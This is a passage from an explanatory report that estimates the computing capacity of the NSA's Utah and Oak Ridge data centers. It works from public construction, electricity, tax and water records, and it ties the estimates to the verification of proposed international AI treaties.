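# Public evidence on the computing capacity of the NSA's Utah and Oak Ridge sites

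## The two sites and the steps from a building to its computing capacity

The National Security Agency (NSA) is part of the US Defense Department. It intercepts foreign communications, breaks codes and protects the government's secret networks, which takes a great deal of computing. The agency runs a large data center at Bluffdale, Utah, and since 2012 the press has reported that it also runs a classified supercomputing program at Oak Ridge National Laboratory in Tennessee. The agency does not publish the computing capacity of either site, so outsiders have to try to estimate it from scattered facts about buildings, power lines, water and money.

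The Utah Data Center ("Bluffdale" for short) stands on Camp Williams, a National Guard post south of Salt Lake City. The NSA and the Army Corps of Engineers, which managed construction, broke ground there in January 2011. According to the NSA's *Groundbreaking Ceremony Held for $1.2 Billion Utah Data Center* (2011), the project was then the Defense Department's largest in the country and would provide a million square feet of building for only 100 to 200 permanent staff. The exterior was complete by the end of May 2013, and the agency planned to have the center running that fall.

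The NSA is formally the executive agent for Bluffdale. When it announced the site's utilities contract, it said that in this role it was responsible for design, construction, maintenance and operation on behalf of the Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which oversees the US intelligence agencies. Machines at Bluffdale may therefore serve agencies other than the NSA. The NSA also has machines elsewhere. KCUR's *Booting Up* (2013) listed smaller centers in Hawaii, Colorado, Texas, Georgia and Maryland, which Bluffdale would join in a single "cloud".

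Officials have described the center's purpose in different ways. In emails to reporters, later released under the Freedom of Information Act, the NSA (2013) called it an outgrowth of the Comprehensive National Cybersecurity Initiative, a 2008 White House program, and said it would protect national security networks and provide intelligence and warnings about cyber threats. Harvey Davis, the agency's director for installations and logistics, instead emphasized foreign intelligence that travels over networks, as Michigan Public (2013) reported. Lonny Anderson, then the NSA's chief information officer, gave the most concrete account. He told KCUR that the cloud would bring together data that the agency used to keep in separate, purpose-built repositories, and that Bluffdale would back up the other centers. In 2006, when storage was concentrated at headquarters outside Washington, a power outage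 had put the NSA out of action for about three days. These accounts are compatible, and they suggest that the center was meant more for storing and searching data than for heavy calculation. But they all date from 2013 or earlier, years before the first large language models, so they are a poor guide to what the halls hold today.

Oak Ridge is harder to describe because the host, Oak Ridge National Laboratory, is a civilian institution. The Department of Energy owns the laboratory, which dates from 1943, and a contractor, UT-Battelle, manages it. Much of its work is open science, and it has long operated some of the world's fastest public supercomputers. Press reports place the NSA's program in Building 5300, which dates from 2006. The laboratory is also planning a second classified building, the Government Computing Facility, with 70 to 100 megawatts of power and cooling. The laboratory's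 fact sheet on the project, *Government Computing Facility*, gives the purpose as classified research and development "to support data analysis" and does not name a customer.

A strategic partnership project is the legal arrangement that lets a civilian laboratory do secret work for an outside customer. The Atomic Energy Act of 1954 allows the Energy Department to open its laboratories to such customers where private facilities are unavailable and the work does not hinder the department's own missions, according to the DOE Office of Science's *Strategic Partnership Projects Policy in the Office of Science*. Under a federal procurement rule, *Terms governing Strategic Partnership Projects*, a laboratory contractor may take on this work only if the sponsor reimburses its full cost and no Energy Department appropriation funds it directly. The department's current order, *Federal Strategic Partnership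 Projects* (2026), requires its Office of Intelligence and Counterintelligence to review and approve every project that an intelligence agency sponsors out of the national or military intelligence budget.

Work for outside sponsors is routine at the Office of Science's laboratories, which received about $1,257 million from such sponsors in fiscal 2024. The DOE Office of Science cites computing capacity paid for by other federal agencies as one of the benefits. Oak Ridge National Laboratory's *DOD Briefing on Using DOE Reimbursable Process FY2012* is a slide presentation that explained to defense agencies how to place orders. An older customer list, the laboratory's *Work for Others Customers*, includes the Defense Department but not the NSA. These documents show that the laboratory can lawfully host the NSA's computers and is planning a large classified building for a customer, but the customer's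 name comes mainly from journalists.

### Why the capacity matters

Proposals to limit AI by treaty have made the question more pressing. Training a leading AI model takes thousands of specialized chips running for months, and a treaty could in principle count the chips. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) drafts such a treaty, led by the United States and China. It would ban training runs above 10^24 arithmetic operations and monitor those above 10^22. Nobody could keep more computing power than 16 H100s outside a monitored facility. (The H100 is an Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick for AI hardware; sixteen of them cost about half a million dollars in 2025.) No government has signed such a treaty, and Scher and colleagues concede that the political will is missing. They also expect that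 every party would want assurance that the others had no secret AI projects, and an intelligence agency's computer halls are an obvious place to look for one.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into confirming that declared computing complies with the rules and confirming that there is no undeclared computing, whether in known data centers or hidden ones. The Bluffdale site is publicly known, and 145,000 people a day drive past it on the interstate, according to KCUR, but outsiders cannot see its equipment. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) concludes that satellites can reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, but this does not help with a building whose location is already public. The paper adds that the size of an electrical load does not show whether it is used for AI. The US government has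 identified 137 cryptocurrency mines in the country, some of which draw up to 500 megawatts.

In *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, Scher and Thiergart (2024) prefer tracking chips to searching for buildings, because the chip supply chain is narrow. Chip tracking could still miss a government data center. Koopmanschap and Barten count 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide, of which researchers have traced 15.7 million to particular companies. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million to remain unexplained even after further research, and ten or twenty thousand chips at a classified site would not stand out among them. Inspection would settle the matter, but one scheme that Harack and colleagues' *Verification for International AI Governance* (2025) describes as workable depends on special verification hardware inside the data centers. An intelligence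 agency would be among the owners least likely to admit equipment approved by a rival.

### From floor space to a training run

Without an inspection, an outsider has to estimate a site's computing capacity from a series of quantities, each building on the ones before: floor space, power supply, actual load, the share of the load that reaches the computers, the type of hardware, its speed, and finally the AI training it could do. A hypothetical data center, unconnected to either site, illustrates the units.

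Floor space is the easiest to learn, since roofs are visible and agencies announce the size of their buildings, but it is also the least informative. In the same email, the NSA described Bluffdale as a million-square-foot facility and as 1.5 million square feet of gross enclosed space, of which only 100,000 were for computers. Anderson told KCUR that nobody should calculate the center's storage from the size of its data halls. Outside estimates of that storage in 2013 ranged from 3 to 12 exabytes, based on blueprints, to as much as a yottabyte (a million exabytes), with another at 5 zettabytes (5,000 exabytes). Floor space also doesn't limit AI much, since by Koopmanschap and Barten's figures 10,000 H100s fit into roughly 2,000 square meters (about 21,500 square feet).

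Power supply is a better clue. A megawatt (MW) is a rate of electricity use, and a site's design capacity is the highest rate its builders allowed for. Suppose the imaginary data center has a design capacity of 20 MW. Figures like this often become public because a large load needs substations and lines that outside organizations must plan and pay for. At Bluffdale, the NSA assigned power, water and sewer service to the Military Installation Development Authority, a public corporation of the state of Utah, and state bodies keep records under state law.

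A site's average load can differ from its design capacity. If the imaginary center averages 12 of its 20 MW, then over the 8,760 hours of a year it uses 12 × 8,760 = 105,120 megawatt-hours, the unit in which utilities bill for electricity. Anyone with the annual bill can divide that total by 8,760 to recover the average load. Without the bill, only the design capacity is available, and people often confuse it with actual use. In June 2013 an Associated Press reporter asked the NSA how much electricity Bluffdale would use each day; the reply gave a capacity, 65 MW of "total technical power", but no figure for daily use. The gap between capacity and use can be wide in a site's early years. An NSA spokeswoman told KCUR that the agency turned on each machine as it was installed, so the load must have started low and climbed.

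Some of the 12 MW goes to cooling, lighting and losses in the electrical equipment. Engineers express this overhead as power usage effectiveness (PUE), the site's total electricity divided by the electricity the computers use. With a PUE of 1.2, the imaginary center has an IT load of 12 ÷ 1.2 = 10 MW. Classified sites seldom publish their PUE, but the uncertainty is limited because large modern data centers mostly fall between about 1.1 and 1.6, and the cooling design narrows the range further.

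The hardware at both sites is secret, so their power supply can't be reliably converted into computing capacity. Disk drives drawing ten megawatts provide almost no capacity for training AI. The same power would run about 10,000 H100 chips, by the rule of thumb of one kilowatt per chip that Koopmanschap and Barten use. Analysts convert other AI chips to H100-equivalents, so 20,000 chips that each work at half the speed of an H100 count as 10,000. This conversion means little for a machine built to break codes or search records, and electricity bills can't be used to distinguish such a machine from one built for AI.

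If the chip is known, the manufacturer's data sheet gives its speed in floating-point operations (FLOP) per second. Multiplying two decimal numbers is one such operation. An H100 performs about 10^15 FLOP/s in the low-precision arithmetic common in AI, so 10,000 of them perform at most about 10^19 FLOP/s. The NSA publishes no such figure for either site. TOP500, the public ranking of supercomputers, has a page for the NSA under the heading "Classified", but the machines on it date from 1993 to 1996. The fastest performed 30.4 billion operations per second.

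The size of a training run is the computing speed multiplied by the time. Real runs are much slower than the chips' data-sheet speed. At 40 percent of peak, the imaginary center does 4 × 10^18 FLOP/s and completes about 3.5 × 10^25 FLOP in 100 days. It would pass the 10^24 FLOP ceiling in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty on the third day. These figures assume that the chips have fast links between them and that the owner is willing to give the whole machine to a single job for months. Outsiders can't check either assumption.

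If only the imaginary center's design capacity were known, it could hold about 18,000 H100s, assuming it ran at its full 20 MW with a PUE of 1.1 and contained no other hardware. It could also be full of disks and have almost no AI capacity. Electricity figures can therefore give an upper limit on AI capacity but not a lower one, and the upper limit rises whenever the owner replaces old chips with ones that do more work per watt.

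### Which evidence to trust

The facts used in this chain vary widely in quality. Roughly ranked from strongest to weakest, the sources are official documents, utility records, named officials, anonymous sources and outside estimates. Official documents are most reliable on details such as area, cost and capacity, and least reliable on a site's purpose, where an agency has an image to protect. They also often describe plans, and the Government Computing Facility is still only a plan. A utility's meter readings are better evidence of actual use than any official document because they record what the site used rather than what was intended.

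Named officials are accountable for what they say, but they choose what to discuss. Davis and Anderson spoke in the months when Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, was leaking the agency's secrets to the press, and both had reason to reassure the public. Anderson's remark about the 2006 outage is more credible than the assurance, in the same interview, that there was "no intent here to become 'Big Brother.'" Anonymous sources may well know more than anyone who speaks on the record, particularly about classified machines, but readers cannot test what they say. An outside estimate is only as reliable as its inputs, whoever makes it. William Binney, who supplied the figure of 5 zettabytes, was an NSA veteran, but he had left the agency years before it broke ground at Bluffdale.

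Repeating a figure adds no evidence for it. The figure of 100,000 square feet of computer space appears in the NSA's emails and in reports by KCUR and Michigan Public, but all three most likely rely on the same piece of evidence. False figures can spread in the same way. In June 2013, the press officer who wrote those emails was warning reporters about a fake NSA website that had a good deal of information about the data center. The NSA told NBC that the site had already fooled several news outlets.

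## Construction and electricity records at Bluffdale

The best public evidence on Bluffdale's capacity dates from before construction, when the Army Corps of Engineers had to tell prospective contractors what the NSA wanted. Much of that description was unclassified. HigherGov's *Utah Data Center* (2009), a page in a procurement database, reproduces the notice to bidders that the Corps posted in December 2009 and revised the following February. The Corps asked for a "Tier III, 65 MW technical data center" with 100,000 square feet of raised floor and 900,000 square feet of technical support and office space. Computers stand on the raised floor, which leaves room underneath for cables and cooling. Tier III is an industry reliability grade, which means that staff can service any piece of power or cooling equipment without shutting the computers down. The Corps also required enough generators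 and batteries to carry the full load if the grid failed.

An annotated plan in James Bamford's 2012 Wired article shows the raised floor in four halls of 25,000 square feet each. Figures for the rest of the complex vary. *Utah Data Center*, a page by the engineering company Jacobs, gives 1.35 million square feet of support space, while a page of the same title by the construction company McAlvain gives a total of 1.4 million. Army Technology, a trade site, adds 500,000 square feet of support facilities, such as the electrical substation and the visitor center, to the Corps' figure of 1 million. The resulting 1.5 million matches the NSA's own figure for gross enclosed space, so the totals probably differ only in which structures they count. Every account that mentions the computer space gives 100,000 square feet, a figure that probably comes from the Corps' specification.

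### How a design figure became a claim about use

The 65 MW figure began as an allowance for growth. *NSA Military Construction, Utah Datacenter FY 2010 Budget Estimates*, a post on the internet forum Democratic Underground, reproduces a May 2009 budget form in which the NSA asked for money to build a data center with 30 MW of "technical load" (a builders' term for IT load) and enough infrastructure to support 65 MW later. In *More on the NSA Utah Data Center*, Miller (2009) found the same division on a Corps website for prospective contractors, with 30 MW in the first phase and possibly another 35 MW in an expansion. DatacenterDynamics, a trade publication, reported that autumn that Congress had funded only the first phase.

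After that, the two phases become hard to tell apart. The Corps' notice to bidders describes a single 65 MW project. The Department of Defense's budget request for the next year, *FY 2011 Military Construction, Defense-Wide*, lists a second installment of $398 million for the Utah project. *Capacity of the Utah Data Center* (2013), a detailed analysis on the intelligence blog Lux Ex Umbra, reports that by 2013 the NSA was describing a site that could deliver 65 MW of "technical load to the raised floor" but would need only 30 MW in its halls when it opened. Most likely, the builders installed the electrical plant for all 65 MW at once and the NSA planned to use the capacity gradually.

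Most press accounts left out the 30 MW figure. Army Technology wrote of a "65MW power requirement". In June 2013 NPR reported that the center "requires 65 megawatts of power, enough for 65,000 homes", and offered the number as a measure of its computing power. Member station WYSU carried the story as *Amid Data Controversy, NSA Builds Its Biggest Data Farm*. Baxtel's *NSA Utah Data Center*, an entry in an industry directory, goes further and states that the center "will constantly use 65 megawatts", which by Baxtel's count would power 33,000 houses. None of these accounts cites a meter reading or a bill. The figure the NSA gave the Associated Press in June 2013 was also a capacity.

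The Corps and the NSA both attached the word "technical" to the 65 MW figure, meaning that it excludes cooling, but most later writers dropped the word. Accounts that give 65 MW as the power of the entire site therefore understate its maximum. The site also used less than 65 MW in its early years, although the figure is often treated as constant use. Lux Ex Umbra put cooling at about 22 MW, partly on the basis of the site's water needs, and total power at about 40 MW at opening and 90 to 95 MW at full load. The full-load figures imply a PUE of 1.4 to 1.5, which is ordinary for a large data center of that period. The cooling estimate could be some way off, but the site's maximum power would still exceed 65 MW.

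A load of 65 MW works out to 650 watts per square foot of raised floor, or 16.25 MW per hall. The first phase alone comes to 300 watts per square foot. In the 2009 budget form, the NSA asked for a power density suited to "high-performance computing devices", which suggests that its planners had more than data storage in mind for Bluffdale. But the agency wrote the form before the design phase began and may only have wanted to keep its options open.

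Baxtel's directory entry also gives each hall "up to 18.75 megawatts of critical power". Four such halls would total 75 MW, which is 10 MW more than the Corps specified and more than the entry gives for the whole center. Engineers sometimes wire each hall for more than its share so that load can move between them, which could explain the difference. However, Baxtel gives no source for the per-hall figure, and no official document supports a total of 75 MW, so the Corps' 65 MW is the better number.

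### Storage estimates from the same floor plan

Outsiders who estimated Bluffdale's storage in 2013 from the same floor plan reached answers more than a thousandfold apart. Forbes obtained blueprints and showed them to Brewster Kahle, the founder of the Internet Archive. Kahle allowed 10 square feet for each server rack, which gives 10,000 racks, and priced them at about $100,000 each, according to Silicon Valley Watcher's *Blueprints reveal NSA's Utah mega storage center is not quite so mega*. KSL's *NSA center may hold less data than expected, blueprints show* reports that he assumed 1.2 petabytes per rack. The total was therefore 12,000 petabytes, or 12 exabytes.

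Lux Ex Umbra reached a similar estimate from quite different assumptions. It allowed 25 to 30 square feet per rack, to leave space for aisles, which left room for only 3,300 to 4,000 racks. But it assumed each rack held 2.5 petabytes, the most that one manufacturer was then advertising, for a total of 8.3 to 10 exabytes. The agreement with Kahle is largely luck. Kahle's racks at the wider spacing would hold 4 to 5 exabytes, and the denser racks at Kahle's spacing would hold 25. Neither set of assumptions is unreasonable for a rough calculation, and floor space can't be used to choose between them.

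Electricity narrows the range somewhat. Kahle estimated that cloud storage needed about 5 MW per exabyte, and later lowered this to 4.2 MW. At the lower rate, the 30 MW planned for opening would support about 7 exabytes and the full 65 MW about 15. Chris Gladwin, of the storage company Cleversafe, had projected a more efficient system for 2014 or 2015. Lux Ex Umbra adjusted his projection to the disk drives of 2013 and found that 10 exabytes would take about 27.5 MW. It gave 7 to 10 exabytes as the most plausible capacity at opening, or 15 to 20 if the NSA also used tape, which needs very little power when idle.

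The low estimate came from Paul Vixie, an internet engineer, who told Forbes that the center would open with less than 3 exabytes. Lux Ex Umbra objected that 30 MW for so little data would mean more than 10 MW per exabyte, an implausibly wasteful rate for a new building. The objection is fair if nearly all the electricity goes to storage, but if a good part of it went to machines that search, decrypt or otherwise process the data, Vixie could have been right without any waste. The electricity figures are equally consistent with a large archive and with a smaller one that has a lot of computing.

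William Binney's estimate of 5 zettabytes, or 5,000 exabytes, is far more than equipment of the period could have stored there. He told NPR that this capacity would hold roughly a century of the world's communications, with space left over for machines that try to break codes. At 4.2 MW per exabyte, 5,000 exabytes would need 21,000 MW, more than 300 times the site's design capacity. At 2.5 petabytes per rack, it would fill two million racks. In a legal declaration of September 2012, Binney had put the capacity much lower, in the range of "multiples of ten" exabytes.

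Lux Ex Umbra suggests that Binney's larger numbers referred to future growth. Disk capacity for a given cost had been rising tenfold every 4.2 years, and at that pace a site with 10 exabytes would reach 5,000 in just over eleven years. NSA officials would not give The Salt Lake Tribune a storage figure, but they said they had planned the center with Moore's law in mind, the expectation that computer hardware keeps getting denser and cheaper. The zettabyte figure, which was wrong for 2013, may therefore have been a forecast whose date was dropped before it reached the headlines.

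Lonny Anderson warned against all such estimates because, as he explained in the NPR broadcast that WFDD carried, having four halls let the agency copy data between them, test equipment in one, and keep some space free. Data stored twice takes up twice the room, and a hall set aside for testing holds little useful data. The same applies to computing, so even if all 65 MW were running, the NSA might never be able to use all of it for one job.

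### The electrical failures of 2012 and 2013

When NPR reported the 65 MW figure in June 2013, contractors were still trying to make the electrical system safe. Gorman's *Meltdowns Hobble NSA Data Center* (Wall Street Journal, October 8, 2013), based on project documents and current and former officials, reported that ten "meltdowns" in thirteen months had prevented the NSA from using its computers at Bluffdale. The failures were arc faults, in which current jumps across a gap between conductors and sets off an explosion. One official described "a flash of lightning inside a 2-foot box". The first came on August 9, 2012, and the last in September 2013, according to Route Fifty's *Meltdowns zap NSA's giant new data center* (2013).

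The damage was small for a project of this size. Data Center Knowledge, summarizing the Journal's report, said that each incident cost up to $100,000 and that more than 50,000 hours of work had gone into finding the cause. Ten incidents would have cost at most $1 million, about the price of ten of Kahle's racks, so the explosions cannot have destroyed halls full of computers. Dice's *NSA Datacenter Delayed 1yr After Series of Explosive Electrical Failures* (2013) says that most of the faults were in the backup generators and that they were found during the tests required before the government would accept the building, so they don't indicate that the site was carrying a heavy load.

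Accounts differ on whether the delay was already over, which affects estimates of the early load. Gorman wrote that the failures had delayed the opening for a year. Route Fifty wrote that operations would be delayed by a year, which would have kept the halls out of use until the autumn of 2014. Gorman's version is more likely. Fox News' *Meltdowns hobble NSA's massive data center*, which reprints the opening of the Journal article, includes a project official's statement that the NSA planned to switch on some of its computers that week. HigherGov's *W912DR10C0094* also gives the construction contract an end date of September 23, 2013, moved up from January 2014.

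The IT load at Bluffdale was therefore close to zero at the start of October 2013. An NSA spokeswoman said the agency had "mitigated" the failures, but officials were still investigating the causes and disagreed about whether the proposed repairs would work. Because machines were coming on one at a time, the load probably took months to reach even the planned 30 MW. An estimate for 2013 or early 2014 that assumes constant use of 65 MW is certainly too high.

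### The energy tax and the $40 million bill

An electricity bill would show how much power the site uses, and in 2013 the Utah legislature nearly created a public record of one. The Utah Legislature's *Military Installation Development Authority Amendments* (2013), or House Bill 325, allowed the state authority that built Bluffdale's utilities to tax electricity sold within its project areas at up to 6 percent of the energy's delivered value. The law placed the tax on the supplier, Rocky Mountain Power, and let the company recover it from the customer as a separate item on the bill. A state cannot tax the federal government directly, and the authority's director, Rick Mayfield, told a Utah Senate committee that this was a way to collect the equivalent.

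Revenue from such a tax would allow a rough estimate of the site's electricity use. If the authority charged the full 6 percent and collected $1.2 million from Bluffdale in a year, the site's bill would have been about $20 million. Dividing the bill by the price per megawatt-hour would give the energy used, and from that the average load. The supplier may keep 1 percent of the tax for its costs, which would barely affect the result. The price is a larger uncertainty, since big customers pay partly for their peak demand, but the estimate would still be better than any now available.

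The NSA objected when it noticed the law, which Governor Gary Herbert had signed on April 1, 2013. On April 26 the agency's logistics director, Harvey Davis, wrote to the governor's staff that the NSA was "quite concerned", according to emails The Salt Lake Tribune (2013) obtained under the state's open records law. Davis said stable utility rates had been a major factor in the choice of Utah, but he did not say how much electricity the agency expected to buy. Jerry Stevenson, the bill's sponsor in the state Senate, said the authority might never apply the tax, and Mayfield had left it out of the next year's budget.

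The Tribune reported that the tax could cost the NSA up to $2.4 million a year, which is 6 percent of a $40 million electricity bill. The $40 million is probably not independent evidence of the site's consumption. The newspaper took it from Bamford's article in Wired, published more than a year before the center opened, when there was no bill to report. The arithmetic suggests that the estimate came from multiplying 65 MW of constant use by a round price of 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. A 65 MW load running all year uses 65 × 8,760 = 569,400 megawatt-hours, which would cost $39.9 million at that price.

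That match does not prove that somebody calculated the figure this way, but it removes most of the figure's value as evidence. The same $40 million would fit the 90 to 95 MW that Lux Ex Umbra estimated for the whole site at full load, if power cost about $50 per megawatt-hour. It would fit the 40 MW estimated for opening if power cost about $114 per megawatt-hour, which seems high for a site the NSA chose partly for its cheap power. Electricity use can be calculated from a bill only if the price is known separately, and here neither the bill nor the price comes from the utility.

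The Military Installation Development Authority's *FY25 Amended Budget* does not show whether the authority ever imposed the tax. It combines taxes from all of the authority's projects in a single revenue line, including those from Falcon Hill, a large commercial development beside Hill Air Force Base. The Utah Data Center has its own lines for spending but none for revenue. The authority's general fund had about $92.8 million in revenues and other sources in fiscal 2024, so even the full $2.4 million would be less than 3 percent of the total. The board's minutes would be a better place to look, since the law requires an ordinance and a board vote before any levy.

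### The Defense Department's energy reports

An appendix to the Department of Defense's *Annual Energy Management Report Fiscal Year 2014* (2015), a report to Congress, lists energy consumption by installation. It covers October 2013 to September 2014, Bluffdale's first year of operation, but has no entry for the site. The NSA's only entry is its headquarters campus at Fort Meade, Maryland, which used 3,211 billion British thermal units (Btu) in 10.3 million square feet of buildings.

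The Fort Meade entry shows how a similar figure for Bluffdale could indicate the scale of its energy use. At 3,412 Btu per kilowatt-hour, Fort Meade used the equivalent of about 941,000 megawatt-hours, an average of 107 MW. That total covers all fuels, including any gas burned for heating, and does not separate computers from offices. If Bluffdale reached its full technical load, its computers alone would use about 60 percent as much energy as the whole headquarters did, in a complex with roughly a seventh of the floor area.

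Utah may be absent because the appendix covers only buildings subject to the government's energy-saving targets. Agencies may exclude a building if it uses too much energy for the targets to be practical or if it has a national security function, and a classified data center could qualify on both counts. The department's excluded buildings used about 17,300 billion Btu in fiscal 2014, an average of roughly 580 MW. If Bluffdale had run at 65 MW all year, it would have accounted for only about a ninth of that. The department does not say which buildings make up the total, so there is no way to tell whether Bluffdale is included.

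The figures that do appear also need some caution. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the previous year's edition and sent questionnaires to the four military services and ten defense agencies, including the NSA. GAO's *Defense Infrastructure* (2016) concluded that the edition was "not fully reliable". It found that the department had copied the submitted data correctly, but that the services and agencies had used different methods to collect it. The practices GAO compared included how organizations report energy used by tenants on another organization's base, and the NSA is such a tenant at Camp Williams. The fiscal 2014 edition was published before GAO made its recommendations, so it probably has the same weakness. This is a reason to treat the 107 MW at Fort Meade as approximate, and it also makes the missing line for Utah poor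 evidence of how much energy that site used.

### Signs of growth since 2014

The most recent published capacity for Bluffdale is lower than the original design. *Data Center Growth in Utah and the United States* (2026), a summary from the University of Utah's Kem C. Gardner Policy Institute, lists the NSA's center at 54 MW. That figure could be either IT load or nameplate capacity, because the institute used nameplate capacity where it could not find IT load and did not mark which figures were which. The institute worked from public permits, company websites, news reports and industry directories, including Baxtel.

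The institute does not explain the 54 MW, but it may have divided 65 MW by a PUE of 1.2, which gives 54.2 MW. That calculation would estimate the power reaching the computers if 65 MW were the power of the entire site. If so, the estimate repeats the old confusion about technical load and contains no new information about the site. The summary's figures for Bluffdale as a whole are also inconsistent, since its map gives the city about 50 MW but the six Bluffdale data centers in its table add up to 100 MW.

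The institute found eight data center projects in Utah that were under construction or had permits in March 2026, and none of them belongs to the NSA. The agency has had other places to put new machines. NPR reported that in May 2013, before Bluffdale opened, the NSA broke ground on another data center at Fort Meade, about two-thirds the size of the one in Utah. Bluffdale was exceptionally large when the NSA planned it. The average new American data center then had a capacity of about 15 MW, but by 2025 the average was more than 65 MW.

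Any growth would most likely have happened inside the existing halls, where a search for new buildings would miss it. The NSA asked in 2009 for infrastructure that could support 65 MW from the start, so it could have more than doubled the initial 30 MW by installing more equipment, perhaps without a new permit. It could also have replaced all of its computers several times since 2013 without using more electricity.

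## Water use at Bluffdale as a measure of its heat

Nearly all the electricity that enters a data center turns into heat, which the cooling system must remove as fast as the machines produce it. A record of that heat would therefore show the site's electricity use almost as well as an electricity bill, which nobody has published for Bluffdale. The NSA removes much of the heat there by evaporating water bought from the city of Bluffdale. The city's accounts fall under Utah's open records law, and reporters have obtained enough of them to support an estimate of the site's load, with a wide margin of error.

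### How the water records became public

Nate Carlisle, a reporter for The Salt Lake Tribune, first requested records about the data center in May 2013. Gizmodo's *Why The NSA Is Even Keeping Its Water Bill a Secret* reports that he received copies with nearly all the water data blacked out. David Sherman, the NSA's associate director for policy and records, defended the secrecy in a letter. He wrote that "one could ultimately determine the computing power and capabilities of the Utah Data Center" from the rate of water use, and deduce from those how much intelligence the agency was collecting.

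Carlisle asked the city again in December 2013. As The Salt Lake Tribune (2014) reported, Bluffdale refused under a state statute that protects records whose release would endanger government property or programs, and said that the NSA did not want the figures disclosed. Carlisle appealed to the State Records Committee, a panel that ruled on such refusals at the time. He argued that the NSA's wishes were irrelevant because the city had created and held the records. The city had also wanted $767.45 to compile the documents, according to Techdirt's *Utah State Records Committee Orders City Of Bluffdale To Reveal Data* (2014).

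At the hearing in March 2014, Bluffdale's city attorney, Vaughn Pickell, said on behalf of military lawyers that disclosure would break federal law because water use would show electricity use, which would show computing power. Ernest Rowley, who represented local governments on the committee, answered that the water belonged to the public, according to Gizmodo's *The NSA Has Been Ordered To Disclose How Much Water It Uses*. DatacenterDynamics' *Committee orders Bluffdale to release NSA data center water records* reports that Patricia Smith-Mansfield, the governor's designee, said that in her opinion the release would not jeopardize the NSA. The committee voted 5–0 to release the records.

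The Utah State Archives' index of rulings, *State Records Committee Decisions & Orders*, lists the dispute as case 14-03 and shows that Carlisle had asked for daily water readings. His newspaper published monthly figures. Daily readings would have been much more useful because anyone could have compared them with the weather. Water use on the hottest days depends mostly on how much heat the computers give off, and the drop on cold days shows how much of the cooling the site can do without water.

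Robert McMillan objected in Wired that Sherman's argument required a big leap of logic. He wrote that engineers can roughly estimate computing power from electricity use, but that water use is harder to interpret because cooling systems use water so differently. Some data centers mist the incoming air, while others run cooling towers. According to Techdirt, the Stanford energy researcher Jonathan Koomey told Wired that nobody could give solid figures for computing capability without knowing more about the building. The objection was fair in 2014 but is weaker now, because the NSA has since disclosed how much of its water it returns, which is one of the facts an outsider would need. The weak step in Sherman's argument is still the last one, from electricity to computing power, because it depends on hardware that the agency keeps secret.

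### Planned and actual use

The planning figures and the metered figures for Bluffdale differ so much that they hardly seem to describe the same building.

| Period or origin | Reported figure | Gallons per day |
|---|---|---|
| Initial planning estimate | 1,200 gallons a minute | 1.7 million |
| Projection cited in the records appeal | 1.2 million gallons a day | 1.2 million |
| Army Corps of Engineers prediction | 1 million gallons a day | 1 million |
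| July 2013, metered | 6.2 million gallons | 200,000 |
| December 2013, metered | 3.8 million gallons | 123,000 |
| January 2014, metered | 4.9 million gallons | 158,000 |
| February 2014, metered | 2.8 million gallons | 100,000 |
| August 2015 | 6.6 million gallons | 213,000 |
| June 2021 to May 2022, city records | 128 million gallons | 351,000 |
| October 2024 to September 2025, city records | 126 million gallons | 345,000 |

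The highest figure, 1.7 million gallons a day, comes from a flow rate of 1,200 gallons a minute. KSL's *New Utah NSA center requires 1.7M gallons of water daily to operate* reported that later estimates were closer to half as much. Alan Packard, the chief engineer of the regional water district that supplies Bluffdale, told the station that his planning allowed for 1,000 to 2,000 acre-feet a year (about 0.9 to 1.8 million gallons a day). He did not expect the site to need that much for several years. In 2013 Michigan Public reported that the computers needed 1.5 million gallons a day to keep from overheating.

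After the city released the monthly totals in the spring of 2014, James Bamford, who had written about the site in 2012, told the Associated Press that he guessed the center was "not up and fully running". He thought it unlikely that the agency had misjudged how much water it would need, since engineers had built many data centers before. Mark Monroe, the chief technology officer of the engineering firm DLB Associates, found the low water use less puzzling. He told Data Center Knowledge (2014) that designers size a cooling system for the hottest hour of the hottest day with every computer running, and that average use could be 20 to 30 percent of that peak even at full load. He also expected the site to use outside air for cooling whenever it was cold enough. But he agreed with Bamford that the center was probably below capacity.

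The contract required the NSA to make a minimum monthly payment, which reached about $32,000 in January 2014. At the discounted price of $2.05 per thousand gallons that Gizmodo reports, $32,000 would buy 15.6 million gallons, or about 510,000 a day. That is 30 percent of the 1.7 million, which puts it at the top of Monroe's range for average use. The payment may also have covered some of the city's costs for pipes and tanks, so this is weak evidence that neither party expected the site to draw 1.7 million gallons on an ordinary day.

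### From gallons to megawatts

In a cooling tower, warm water from the building trickles down through moving air, and some of it evaporates. Evaporating a kilogram of water takes about 2.43 megajoules of heat at the temperatures in a tower. A gallon weighs 3.785 kilograms, so each gallon that evaporates carries away about 9.2 megajoules, or 2.56 kilowatt-hours.

Not all of the water evaporates. The minerals in it stay behind and build up, and operators have to drain some of the water before scale forms on the equipment. The number of times they let the minerals concentrate is the cycles of concentration, C. If the drained water is C times as mineral-rich as the supply, then in steady operation the amount drained must be 1/C of the amount supplied, or minerals would keep accumulating. The rest evaporates. In symbols:

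water supplied = water evaporated × C/(C − 1)

At C = 4, for example, a quarter of the supply goes down the drain and three quarters evaporate.

The most recent annual total comes from Grist, an environmental news outlet, which worked with the Tribune to collect records from Utah's water providers. The NSA site consumed more than 126 million gallons between October 2024 and September 2025. If all of it had evaporated, the sum would be:

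1. 126 million gallons × 3.785 = 477 million kilograms
2. 477 million kilograms × 2.43 = 1,159 million megajoules
3. 1,159 million megajoules ÷ 31.5 million seconds in a year = 36.8 megajoules per second, or about 37 MW

At C = 4 only three quarters of the water evaporates, and the result falls to 27.6 MW, or about 28 MW.

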